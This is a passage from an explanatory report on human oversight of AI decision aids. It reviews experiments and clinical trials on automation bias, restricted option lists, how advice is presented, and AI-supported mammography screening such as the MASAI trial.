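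The AI's omissions still affected people's answers. In one version of the system, people whose first range contained the right number dropped it in 35.3 per cent of cases when the AI had left it out, and in 5.1 per cent when the AI had included it. In another version, people who had started without the right number found it in 35.8 per cent of cases when the AI listed it, and in 6.4 per cent when it didn't. The pictures that misled the AI may also have been harder for people, so the lists may not account for all of either difference.

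These figures support both sides of the argument about overrides. More than a third of people gave up a right answer that the AI had omitted, even though they were free to disagree. But nearly two thirds kept it, which none of them could have done if they had been required to choose from the AI's list.

### Arguments for and against the restriction

A compulsory list conflicts with the principle that an operator must always be able to override the system, which the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk uses. The argument for a compulsory list is that good results don't depend on operators knowing when to trust the machine. Most other attempts to improve human oversight do depend on this skill, and people are often bad at it. The designer also knows roughly how often the list will exclude the right answer, whereas the number of mistakes under free choice depends on each operator's judgement.

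Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez point out that people already accept such limits, because automated systems on aircraft stop pilots from taking certain actions. The comparison is inexact because the interlock on reverse thrust blocks one action that is dangerous in a condition a sensor can measure, while a prediction set blocks every answer that a model rates as unlikely, including any that are true.

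A more serious difficulty is that neither experiment gave people knowledge the AI lacked. The participants and the classifier were given the same noisy photographs, and the wildfire network had the full state of the game. Operators in high-impact decisions often do know something more. A caseworker may have just spoken to the claimant, and the pilots approaching Hamburg could guess that Hanover would fill up. If the diversion tool had allowed only its three recommended airports, the pilots couldn't have chosen Berlin. Hullman and colleagues note that putting people in charge of a decision makes little sense if they know nothing about how the facts of a case relate to the outcome. People who must choose from a list, as the wildfire players did, can still use such knowledge to pick among its options, but they can't use it to choose a better option that the list omits.

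Compulsory lists are hard to certify for rare decisions. To certify that a list harms no more than one case in 1,000, a designer needs at least 999 past cases with known answers, and the list must not have caused harm in any of them. A hospital may have that many skin photographs, but an army is unlikely to have 999 comparable decisions about whether to fire. Noorani and colleagues' 2026 system doesn't need past cases. It adjusts the lists after each new case, lengthening later ones whenever a right answer was missing, so it corrects for mistakes only after they have harmed someone. Its guarantee holds even if people or cases change, but takes time to become useful. With a step size of 0.1, the harm rate may still exceed its target by 11 percentage points after 100 cases, and by 1.1 points after 1,000.

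Average accuracy is the wrong measure when the stakes are high. Hullman and colleagues point out that a doctor may be right to follow up on melanoma even when psoriasis is more likely. The list for the skin patient left out melanoma because the model gave it only a 6 per cent probability, but a doctor might reasonably test for a dangerous cancer at those odds. In the invented example, if each wrong answer caused by an omission were ten times as bad as an ordinary mistake, and people choosing freely avoided all 30 of those errors, free choice would be worse only if they also abandoned a right choice in more than 37 per cent of the 808 cases.

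The guarantee is less reliable for unfamiliar cases. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) describes an experiment in which about 600 people labelled photographs, some of them distorted by effects such as blur, snow or frost. People chose from 1,000 possible labels and could ignore the AI's lists of suggestions. The lists contained the right label for 96 per cent of ordinary pictures, but typically for only about 80 per cent of distorted ones, because the pictures used for calibration had no distortion. If people had been required to choose from the lists, the right label would have been unavailable about five times as often for distorted pictures as for ordinary ones.

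The lists grew longer when the model was unsure. On the hardest distorted pictures they had about 30 labels in one group and 90 in another. A list that long saves little work, but it lets the user see that something is wrong. The user gets no such warning when the model is confident for a bad reason, as with an airport ranking that doesn't include traffic. When a compulsory list has only one entry, the operator has nothing to decide, so the system is automatic in practice for those cases, even if a caseworker clicks on the answer.

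Restricting the choice is easiest to defend for frequent, similar decisions that an organisation can check quickly and reverse easily, such as sorting documents by type. For rare, grave or unfamiliar decisions, the experiments don't justify removing the override, but they do suggest making it slightly harder to use on impulse. In the picture experiment, "Other" was just one more option in a multiple-choice question, and Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez didn't test requiring people to give a reason or consult a colleague first.

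An organisation could compare all three versions with its own staff, using past cases with known answers. In some of those cases, the right answer should depend on a fact that the staff know but that isn't in the model's data. Otherwise, the test would be biased towards the compulsory list.

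## Experiments on how alternatives are shown and reviewers are prompted

A list of alternatives can lead an operator to a bad choice even if everything on it is true and the operator is free to ignore it. In the Hamburg diversion, the tool could report the weather correctly for every airport and still leave Berlin unmarked. It could list Hanover first, or preselect it so that a single tap accepts it. It could also give Hanover a score of 87.4, which looks exact even though the calculation ignores traffic. Researchers have measured some of these effects and tested several ways to make people more careful.

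### Omissions, order, defaults and false precision

Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, studied how omissions from an AI system's list of diagnoses affected 22 physicians. Each physician read 16 written cases and had two minutes per case to name up to three likely diagnoses. Half of them also saw the system's list of ten diagnoses, which left out the right one in eight of the cases. In those eight, 56 per cent of the diagnoses from physicians with the list were on it, compared with about 41 per cent from physicians without it, so the list shifted about 15 answers in 100.

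*Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* gives the main results of the same trial. When the list left out the right diagnosis, physicians who saw the list found that diagnosis in 30.7 per cent of cases, compared with 38.6 per cent for those without it. When the list included the right diagnosis, the figures were 84.1 per cent with the list and 72.7 per cent without it. Neither difference is statistically significant with so few physicians. Overall accuracy was almost the same with and without the list (57.4 and 56.3 per cent), so a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy could conclude that the list had no effect.

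Lists also tend to lack an entry for "not enough information". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were much less willing to say they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong. Paying people for accuracy made them more willing to admit it, both with and without advice, but the advice still reduced their willingness.

Most evidence on the order in which information is shown comes from shopping studies. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people product descriptions, each followed by an AI summary of customer reviews and by actual reviews, in either order. The summary had more influence on people who read it first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary. They often underestimated how much the summary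 had swayed them, so asking operators what influenced them is a poor way to find out.

That experiment varied the order of two sources, not of options on a list. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), people who chose between products without AI advice showed an order effect of 4 percentage points, which was not significant. AI agents were much more sensitive to order. When the products were closely matched, order significantly affected the choices of 13 of the 17 models, usually in favour of the product they saw second. If an AI agent compiles the short list, the order in which it reads the options may determine which ones the operator sees. Developers can check this by shuffling the options and running the agent again.

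A default has an advantage because accepting it takes less work than changing it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one. The extra work led people to correct fewer figures and accept more wrong ones. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably.

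This is a problem for software such as Flyways, which asks dispatchers for a reason when they reject a suggestion. If accepting takes one click, the question may discourage rejections. Asking for a reason for both accepting and rejecting would be fairer but slower. The same result is a reason not to make overriding harder, unless tests show that operators override too often.

A precise number can make a weak estimate seem more reliable than it is. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) simulated one assistant whose stated confidence matched its accuracy and another that overstated it. The overconfident assistant's stated confidence averaged about 72.5 per cent, but it was right only 64 per cent of the time. Its users reported low trust more often. They saw the right answer after every question, which gave them a good chance of noticing the mismatch. Caseworkers who rarely learn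 the right answer have little chance of noticing an inflated score.

### One recommendation or several options

Showing several options seems safer than showing one, because the operator then has to compare them. The researchers who ran the storm-routing experiments with pilots proposed this but didn't test it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of something close to it with 228 American critical care physicians. A physician treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has to decide how much fluid to give and how much of the drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI system estimates the risk of death for twelve combinations of fluid and drug doses.

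One group of physicians saw the combination with the lowest estimated risk. Another saw the two or three lowest-risk combinations as options to consider, and a third saw the one to three highest-risk combinations as options to avoid. All the physicians also decided one case without advice. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. The researchers deliberately used complex cases, in which the system tends to do badly.

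| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the advice formats did significantly better or worse than no advice. Recommending a single option did significantly better than listing options to avoid, the opposite of what would be expected if less prescriptive advice left people freer to think.

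Physicians with one recommendation often used it as a starting point. When it was poor, they tended to choose a similar treatment that differed slightly in amount, and such treatments were optimal far more often than less similar ones. Physicians with several options chose one of them 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 15.6 per cent for the same treatments without advice, and they were about as likely to do so when the options were poor. One physician complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Warnings could also do harm. When the advice on which treatments to avoid was poor, the share of physicians choosing one of those treatments fell from 15.5 to 4.1 per cent, although some of them were good.

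This result probably applies best to decisions about amounts. A physician who doubts a dose can give a little less, but a caseworker must either stop a payment or continue it. In the Delft helicopter experiment, where the best route often lay on the other side of the bad weather, a single suggestion made pilots do worse.

### Making people stop and think

A "cognitive forcing" step is meant to stop people from accepting advice too quickly. In the best-known experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such steps with 199 people. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) reports that people given these steps followed wrong advice somewhat less often than people given ordinary explanations, but their overall performance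 was not significantly better, and they liked these versions least.

Later experiments suggest that deciding before seeing the AI's answer is weak protection against its errors. For *Engaging with AI* (2025), Chen, Luo and Sra had 108 people answer 20 questions each about meal planning for diabetes, first alone and then with the AI's answer in view. On questions that the AI got wrong, participants initially gave 203 right answers, but they abandoned 94 of them (46 per cent) after seeing the AI's answer. No group saw the AI's answer from the start, so the figure might have been higher without the first step. Deciding first can also make experts too attached to their own answer. In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who decided first made less use of advice from a more accurate AI.

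Srinivasan and Thomason tried to interrupt people only when they were likely to be careless. Graduates each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 written cases. For each problem, they decided alone, saw the assistant's answer and decided again, then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. People accepted more of the assistant's wrong answers when their trust was high. Doctors accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower.

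The researchers then had the assistant add one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong whenever a person's trust was above 8. When the person and the assistant had initially disagreed, these counter-explanations cut over-reliance at high trust by 10 to 23 per cent and improved final accuracy by 8 to 20 per cent. A forced ten-second pause, tested only on the science questions, also helped people with high trust. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people with low trust.

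Showing the counter-explanations every time worked less well. With the overconfident assistant, people with high trust who always saw them did worse than people who never did. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may examine such reasons less closely when they always appear, as often happens with warnings.

The groups had only 20 or 30 people each. The method is also hard to use in practice because people have to report their trust after every case. The researchers tried to estimate trust from behaviour instead, but the estimates weren't accurate enough. A workplace could ask for trust ratings occasionally, but staff who rarely learn the right answer would have little to base them on.

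Chen and colleagues' participants also received one of six aids after seeing the AI's answer, with 18 people per aid. Accuracy rose significantly in the group that saw the AI's confidence beside an estimate of their own. It did not rise significantly among people who got AI-generated questions meant to make them reflect, or among those who had to enter their own confidence and guess the AI's. Chen and colleagues think the questions probably overloaded people. They may be right, but 18 people are too few to rule out a useful benefit. A significant rise in one group but not in another also doesn't show that the first aid is better. A confidence display can help only if the AI's stated confidence matches how often it is right, which the developer has to check against real outcomes.

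### Advice from several AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested whether consulting several AI systems helps people catch the errors of one. The study had 348 participants. In the main experiment, 260 of them predicted a person's income bracket, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They made 50 predictions each, first alone and then with written advice from one, three or five AIs, each of which was right 70 per cent of the time.

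People were more accurate with three AIs than with one on the income task (73.7 per cent against 70.6) and the dating task (a median of 68 per cent against 64), but there was no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. With five, people's accuracy improved when four agreed but not when they split three to two.

Agreement among the AIs had a strong effect. The table covers cases in the three-AI groups where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

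| Task | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: all three AIs agreed | Same: one AI dissented | Switched to a right majority: all three AIs agreed | Same: one AI dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A single dissenting AI made people far more likely to defend a right answer, but also less likely to correct a wrong one. Some participants said they felt pressure to go along with the majority. Others treated the AIs' answers as votes, which can be reasonable. If three AIs are each right 70 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently, they are right in about 93 per cent of the cases where they all agree. But if they always make the same mistakes, they always agree and are right only 70 per cent of the time. An operator can't tell from three matching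 answers alone whether the AIs' mistakes are independent.

Tsuchiya and Baba chose AIs whose predictions varied. The predictions of three commercial models that work from the same data may vary less, so an organisation should measure how often the models are wrong on the same cases before it shows operators a panel of them.

### Evidence for every option instead of a recommendation

Miller proposes the more basic change of not giving recommendations for serious decisions that are rare enough to leave time for thought. He compares two imaginary friends: Bluster, who always tells you the answer and then justifies it, and Prudence, who asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most current systems behave like Bluster, and Miller argues that this makes people fixate on one answer and look for reasons to accept or reject it. Experts tend to narrow the options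 by intuition and then test each one, so a system like Prudence would fit how they already work. When Miller described the two friends in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. This is weak support for the proposal, since the Delft pilots also preferred the display that led them to the worst decisions.

Le and colleagues built such a system for judging whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. For each fact *x* about the house and each possible price class *h*, it calculates the weight of evidence:

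$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Suppose 30 per cent of low-priced houses lack air conditioning, compared with 10 per cent of the others. The ratio is 3 and its logarithm is positive, so a lack of air conditioning is evidence for a low price. If the ratio were below 1, it would be evidence against a low price. The person sees these weights for every price class and combines them with whatever else they know.

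The 302 participants each judged 12 houses, and the AI was wrong about half of them. One group saw the AI's recommendation with the evidence behind it. Another saw the same evidence without the recommendation, and a third saw the evidence for all three price classes.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for all three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
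| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a person gives and what turns out to be true, so it penalises confident mistakes most. The group with evidence for all three classes had significantly better scores than either of the other groups and took no longer than they did.

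However, the benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong. Showing evidence for every class instead of a recommendation prevented at most 21 errors per 100 wrong predictions and added about 7 per 100 right ones. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, the change would reduce errors only where the AI is wrong in at least 24 per cent of cases, and many systems in use are wrong less often. The case for hiding the recommendation is therefore strongest where following a wrong one does much more damage than ignoring a right one.

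Evidence can also mislead people when the system gives no recommendation, because the evidence can still contain the model's errors. For one house, the evidence favoured a medium price when the true price was high, and the participants who saw the evidence for all three classes chose medium.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no significant gain from a similar design. The 375 participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age and education. These are the average Brier scores of the five groups:

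| Help from the AI | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 |
| None | 0.200 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence on request (closest to Miller's proposal) | 0.230 |

The differences are not statistically significant, and each person's score is noisy because it is based on only four cases. In the last group, 63 per cent of people opened all the evidence in every round. People who got evidence in any form took longer than those who got only a recommendation.

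The two experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Le and colleagues had no unaided group, and their recommendation always came with evidence. In Kornowicz's experiment, the group given both a recommendation and evidence also scored slightly worse than the group given only evidence, but a bare recommendation had the best average score of all. An organisation that wants to try Miller's idea should therefore compare it with a bare recommendation as well as with one that has many explanations. It should also show the evidence by default, because people in a hurry may not ask for it.

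### Equal accuracy with different errors

Brier scores and accuracy can both miss a change in the kind of mistake people make. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for such a change by measuring sensitivity and the decision threshold separately. Their 290 participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Sensitivity is the measure used earlier for reviewers, here $z(H) - z(F)$, where *H* is the share of real themes a person accepts and *F* the share of false ones. The threshold combines the same two values:

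$$\text{threshold} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A high threshold means that a person needs a lot of evidence before saying yes. With a low threshold, a little is enough.

Suppose two investigators check 1,000 benefit claims, of which 500 are fraudulent. The numbers are invented.

| | Investigator A | Investigator B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 350 (70%) | 400 (80%) |
| Honest claimants accused | 100 (20%) | 150 (30%) |
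| Correct decisions | 750 | 750 |
| Sensitivity | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Threshold | +0.16 | −0.16 |

A and B are both right 75 per cent of the time and equally good at telling fraud from honesty, but B accuses 50 more honest people than A. If a new display made every A judge like B, an accuracy test would show no change.

Benk and Miller found a shift in this direction. One of their five groups worked without AI. The others had a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations, or the tools alone. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Compared with the group without AI, the threshold was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone, 0.34 lower with an added explanation and 0.21 lower with added tools. With the tools alone it was 0.09 lower, which was not a significant difference. The tools-only group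 was also the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for the group with a recommendation alone.

Calling the shift a bias is a little unfair, because the participants started out very cautious and a lower threshold may have brought some of them closer to a sensible balance. Whether the shift does harm depends on what a wrong "yes" leads to, such as a second scan or an accusation of fraud. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible, because people who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but similar thresholds. Their participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so this is weak evidence about trained investigators.

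### When person and AI together beat either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, is the broadest summary of such experiments. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses appeared in tasks where people made decisions, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content. The combination beat both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better.

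The diabetes experiment fits that pattern. By Chen and colleagues' counts, people alone were right 64.6 per cent of the time and the AI 77.5 per cent. People who had seen the AI's answer were right 67.5 per cent of the time, so the advice helped, but they would have scored ten percentage points higher by always copying it.

The wildfire game is an exception, since players slightly beat a stronger AI. But if the general pattern holds, reviewers will lower average accuracy in more decisions as models improve. As with compulsory lists, higher average accuracy isn't enough to justify removing the reviewer's power over high-impact decisions, where some mistakes are far worse than others and the reviewer may know something the AI doesn't. Still, an organisation can't assume that a person and an AI will combine their strengths.

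*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 more recent studies, most from 2023 to 2025, that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Explanations and other interventions helped people do this in seven studies, made them worse at it in five and had no clear effect in six. This count ignores the size of the studies and of their effects, so it is cruder than a meta-analysis, but it gives little reason to expect an untested prompt to work. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, who have less knowledge to check the advice against than a doctor or caseworker does.

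## Trials with doctors and other clinicians

Trials with clinicians are a fairer test of review in serious work than experiments with novices. Some are reader studies, in which clinicians judge past cases whose answers the researchers already know. The researchers can include as many AI errors as they like. Trials in live care can show whether a review arrangement helps real patients, but they show less about how a doctor responds when the AI is wrong, because a missed cancer may take two years to be discovered.

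### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

In a reader study published in 2023, researchers at Peking University Third Hospital asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to judge from MRI scans whether a knee ligament had ruptured. Each clinician read the same 200 scans twice, once with the AI's diagnosis and confidence on the screen and once without. The two rounds were 14 days apart and in random order.

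With the AI, average accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, but the researchers attributed 45.5 per cent of the remaining errors to automation bias. They counted an error this way when the AI was wrong and the same clinician had diagnosed the same scan correctly without it. This was true of 132 of the 290 wrong diagnoses among the 8,000 made with the AI. The table shows all 8,000 diagnoses.

| Clinician's diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong |
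|---|---|---|
| Right alone, right with AI | 79.9% | 5.3% |
| Right alone, wrong with AI | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Wrong alone, right with AI | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| Wrong alone, wrong with AI | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The 45.5 per cent is a share of errors, not of decisions. The AI misled clinicians in 1.7 per cent of diagnoses and corrected them in 10.4 per cent. The AI may have had little effect in some of the 132 cases, because people sometimes change their minds on a second reading. In 0.8 per cent of diagnoses, clinicians went from wrong to right even though the AI was wrong. If about as many went from right to wrong by chance, automation bias would explain roughly a quarter of the errors.

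The table also gives real values for the rates that were hypothetical in the theory section. The AI was wrong in 9.1 per cent of cases. Clinicians got 67 per cent of those cases right when they saw the AI's answer, compared with 77 per cent on their own, and they changed fewer than 1 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. Their review cut the error rate from 9.1 to 3.6 per cent, so the clinicians and the AI did better together than either did alone, which is unusual for a decision task.

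| | Sports medicine experts | Sports medicine trainees | Other orthopaedic doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 96.5% | 89.8% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy with AI | 98.2% | 96.2% | 95.5% |
| Times the AI corrected each clinician | 4.4 | 15.7 | 36.1 |
| Times the AI misled each clinician | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.5 |

The AI misled the doctors without specialist training most often, but it also corrected them eight times for every time it misled them. For the experts, the ratio was less than three to one.

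Warnings didn't solve the problem. Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes and told them not to rely on it completely, especially when its confidence was low. The AI still misled them most often when its confidence was only 25 per cent. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that it had misled them. This is a bad sign for rules that depend on operators being aware of automation bias.

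The researchers proposed withholding the AI's diagnosis when its output falls in a range where it misleads clinicians more often than it corrects them. That applied to 16 of the 200 scans. In a simulation, the cases in which the AI misled clinicians fell from 132 to 77, the cases in which it corrected them fell from 833 to 806, and total errors fell from 290 to 265. The simulation used the same readings that had set the range, and it assumed that clinicians who saw no AI diagnosis would answer as they had alone. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) explores a similar approach, partly because predictions can be less accurate for some groups of patients.

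### Wrong suggestions about mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

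| Radiologists | Right ratings when the suggestion was right | Right ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions probably overstates the harm, since some of it may be the benefit of good advice, and there is no comparison with ratings made without a suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

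*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested readers on real errors made by a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and read them again with it six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. Readers found a median of 71 per cent of these cancers without the AI and 39 per cent with it.

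False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 mammograms where the software had marked something harmless, readers correctly cleared 39 per cent with the AI and 21 per cent without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the software made three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an abnormality there without the AI, but two did with it, possibly because the low scores reassured them.

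Another possible explanation for both results is that readers called back fewer women in the second round. Everyone read without the AI first, so the design can't fully separate the effect of the AI from that of a second reading. The eye-tracking data give some support to the AI explanation, because readers looked at fewer points per second on the cancers the AI had missed. The drop was small, from 0.47 to 0.44.

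If the explanation is right, readers treat the absence of a mark as advice. The plan to withhold doubtful diagnoses could then mislead clinicians, who could take a blank space to mean that nothing is wrong. The screen should show that the AI has given no opinion.

AI support can still improve average accuracy. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* found that radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, were on average better at telling which ones had cancer when they used AI. The set was not weighted toward cases the software got wrong.

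Studies in other specialties also suggest that beginners are more vulnerable. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists look for bulges in brain arteries on 20 scans, half of which included a false AI finding. The false findings swayed the inexperienced radiologists most. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* concludes that young pathologists are the most vulnerable.

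It's less clear that doctors defer to a machine more than to a colleague. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision after a wrong first opinion if it came from an AI rather than a human. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8 per cent against 85.0), because it raised more false alarms. A hospital that adds a second human reader should therefore hide the first opinion from them, whether it came from a person or an AI.

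### Flawed advice from language models

A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at that spot, but Sánchez argues that checking a fluently written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so wrong advice may be harder to catch. This is plausible, though none of the trials Sánchez reviews tested it directly.

One randomised trial gave 44 physicians access to a language model while they worked through six written cases. Some got the model's ordinary suggestions, while others got suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the cases. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI and could choose whether to consult the model. Those who received the flawed suggestions still reasoned less accurately than the others.

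The trial had no untrained group, so it shows that training didn't fully protect these physicians, but not whether it helped. It also compared flawed AI advice with ordinary AI advice, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done without any. A better test would randomise both the training and the errors, and add a group without AI.

It is less clear whether experience protects doctors from bad written advice than from bad advice about scans. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, which tested a different kind of decision aid, found that clinicians were right 62.5 per cent of the time when the aid suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0 per cent when it didn't. Trainees and fully trained clinicians relied on it in different ways. Clinicians' confidence did not vary with whether the aid was right, so asking them how sure they are would be a poor way to find cases that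 need a second look.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76 per cent with it and 74 per cent without, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The researchers suggested that physicians had dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, or had asked the model poor questions, but the trial didn't measure either.

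GPT-4 is far weaker than the language models available in late 2026, so a doctor who ignores a current model may miss more useful advice. But if a hospital responds by telling its doctors to trust the model more, they would also be more likely to follow errors like the planted ones that misled the 44 physicians.

### One radiologist or two

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a different use of AI in live breast screening, in which software determined how much human review each scan received. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish programme. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard double reading or screening that used an AI risk score from 1 to 10.

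The developers had calibrated the software so that about a tenth of examinations got each score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists saw the marks only when they turned them on at the end of the reading. Radiologists had instructions to call back women in the top 1 per cent unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The software failed to analyse 342 examinations, which went to the normal double reading instead. This simple fallback works as long as the clinic has enough radiologists.

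Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
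| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost no extra false alarms and 44 per cent fewer readings. This is strong evidence that a clinic can safely give most examinations less review if a risk score selects the ones that get more. At least one radiologist still read every examination, so the result doesn't support removing review altogether.

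The result for missed cancers is weaker. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, but the difference is not statistically significant. The true effect could be anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial did rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, as it was designed to do.

Screening with AI also found 76 more cancers while reducing interval cancers by only 11. Many of the others would probably have been found at the next screening round, and finding them early may help, but some might never have made the woman ill. The trial didn't measure deaths or such overdiagnosis.

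### What the average can hide

MASAI compared the overall results of screening with and without AI, so it doesn't show how often radiologists caught the AI's errors. Suppose that two radiologists without AI find 75 of 100 cancers, and that the AI flags 85 of the 100. With the AI's help, radiologists find 81 of the flagged cancers instead of 64, but only 6 of the 15 that the AI missed instead of 11. The total rises from 75 to 87, although radiologists have become much worse at catching the AI's misses. These numbers are invented, but the fall from 11 to 6 is similar to the one that Taib and colleagues measured. The five women whose cancers would have been found without AI suffer counterfactual harm, and they can't be identified from a trial's average.

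This could matter because examinations that the AI rates as low risk get only one reader, who can see the risk score from the start. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined the AI scores of past Norwegian mammograms. With the software version used in MASAI, 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening scored 10, but only 45.0 per cent of interval cancers did. More than half of those interval cancers would therefore have had a single reader under the MASAI rule. Some interval cancers are not yet visible at screening, so a low score isn't always a mistake.

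The results are also averages across 16 radiologists, so one of them could have followed every score without changing the totals much. Eleven read more than 5,000 examinations a year and most had over five years' experience, so a clinic with less practised staff might get different results. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the MASAI team is now running the AI on the control group's examinations to compare how radiologists perform at low and high scores. That will help show how the AI affects radiologists as a group. To check whether a particular radiologist catches the AI's errors, a clinic would have to plant cancers the AI is known to have missed among the low-scoring examinations.

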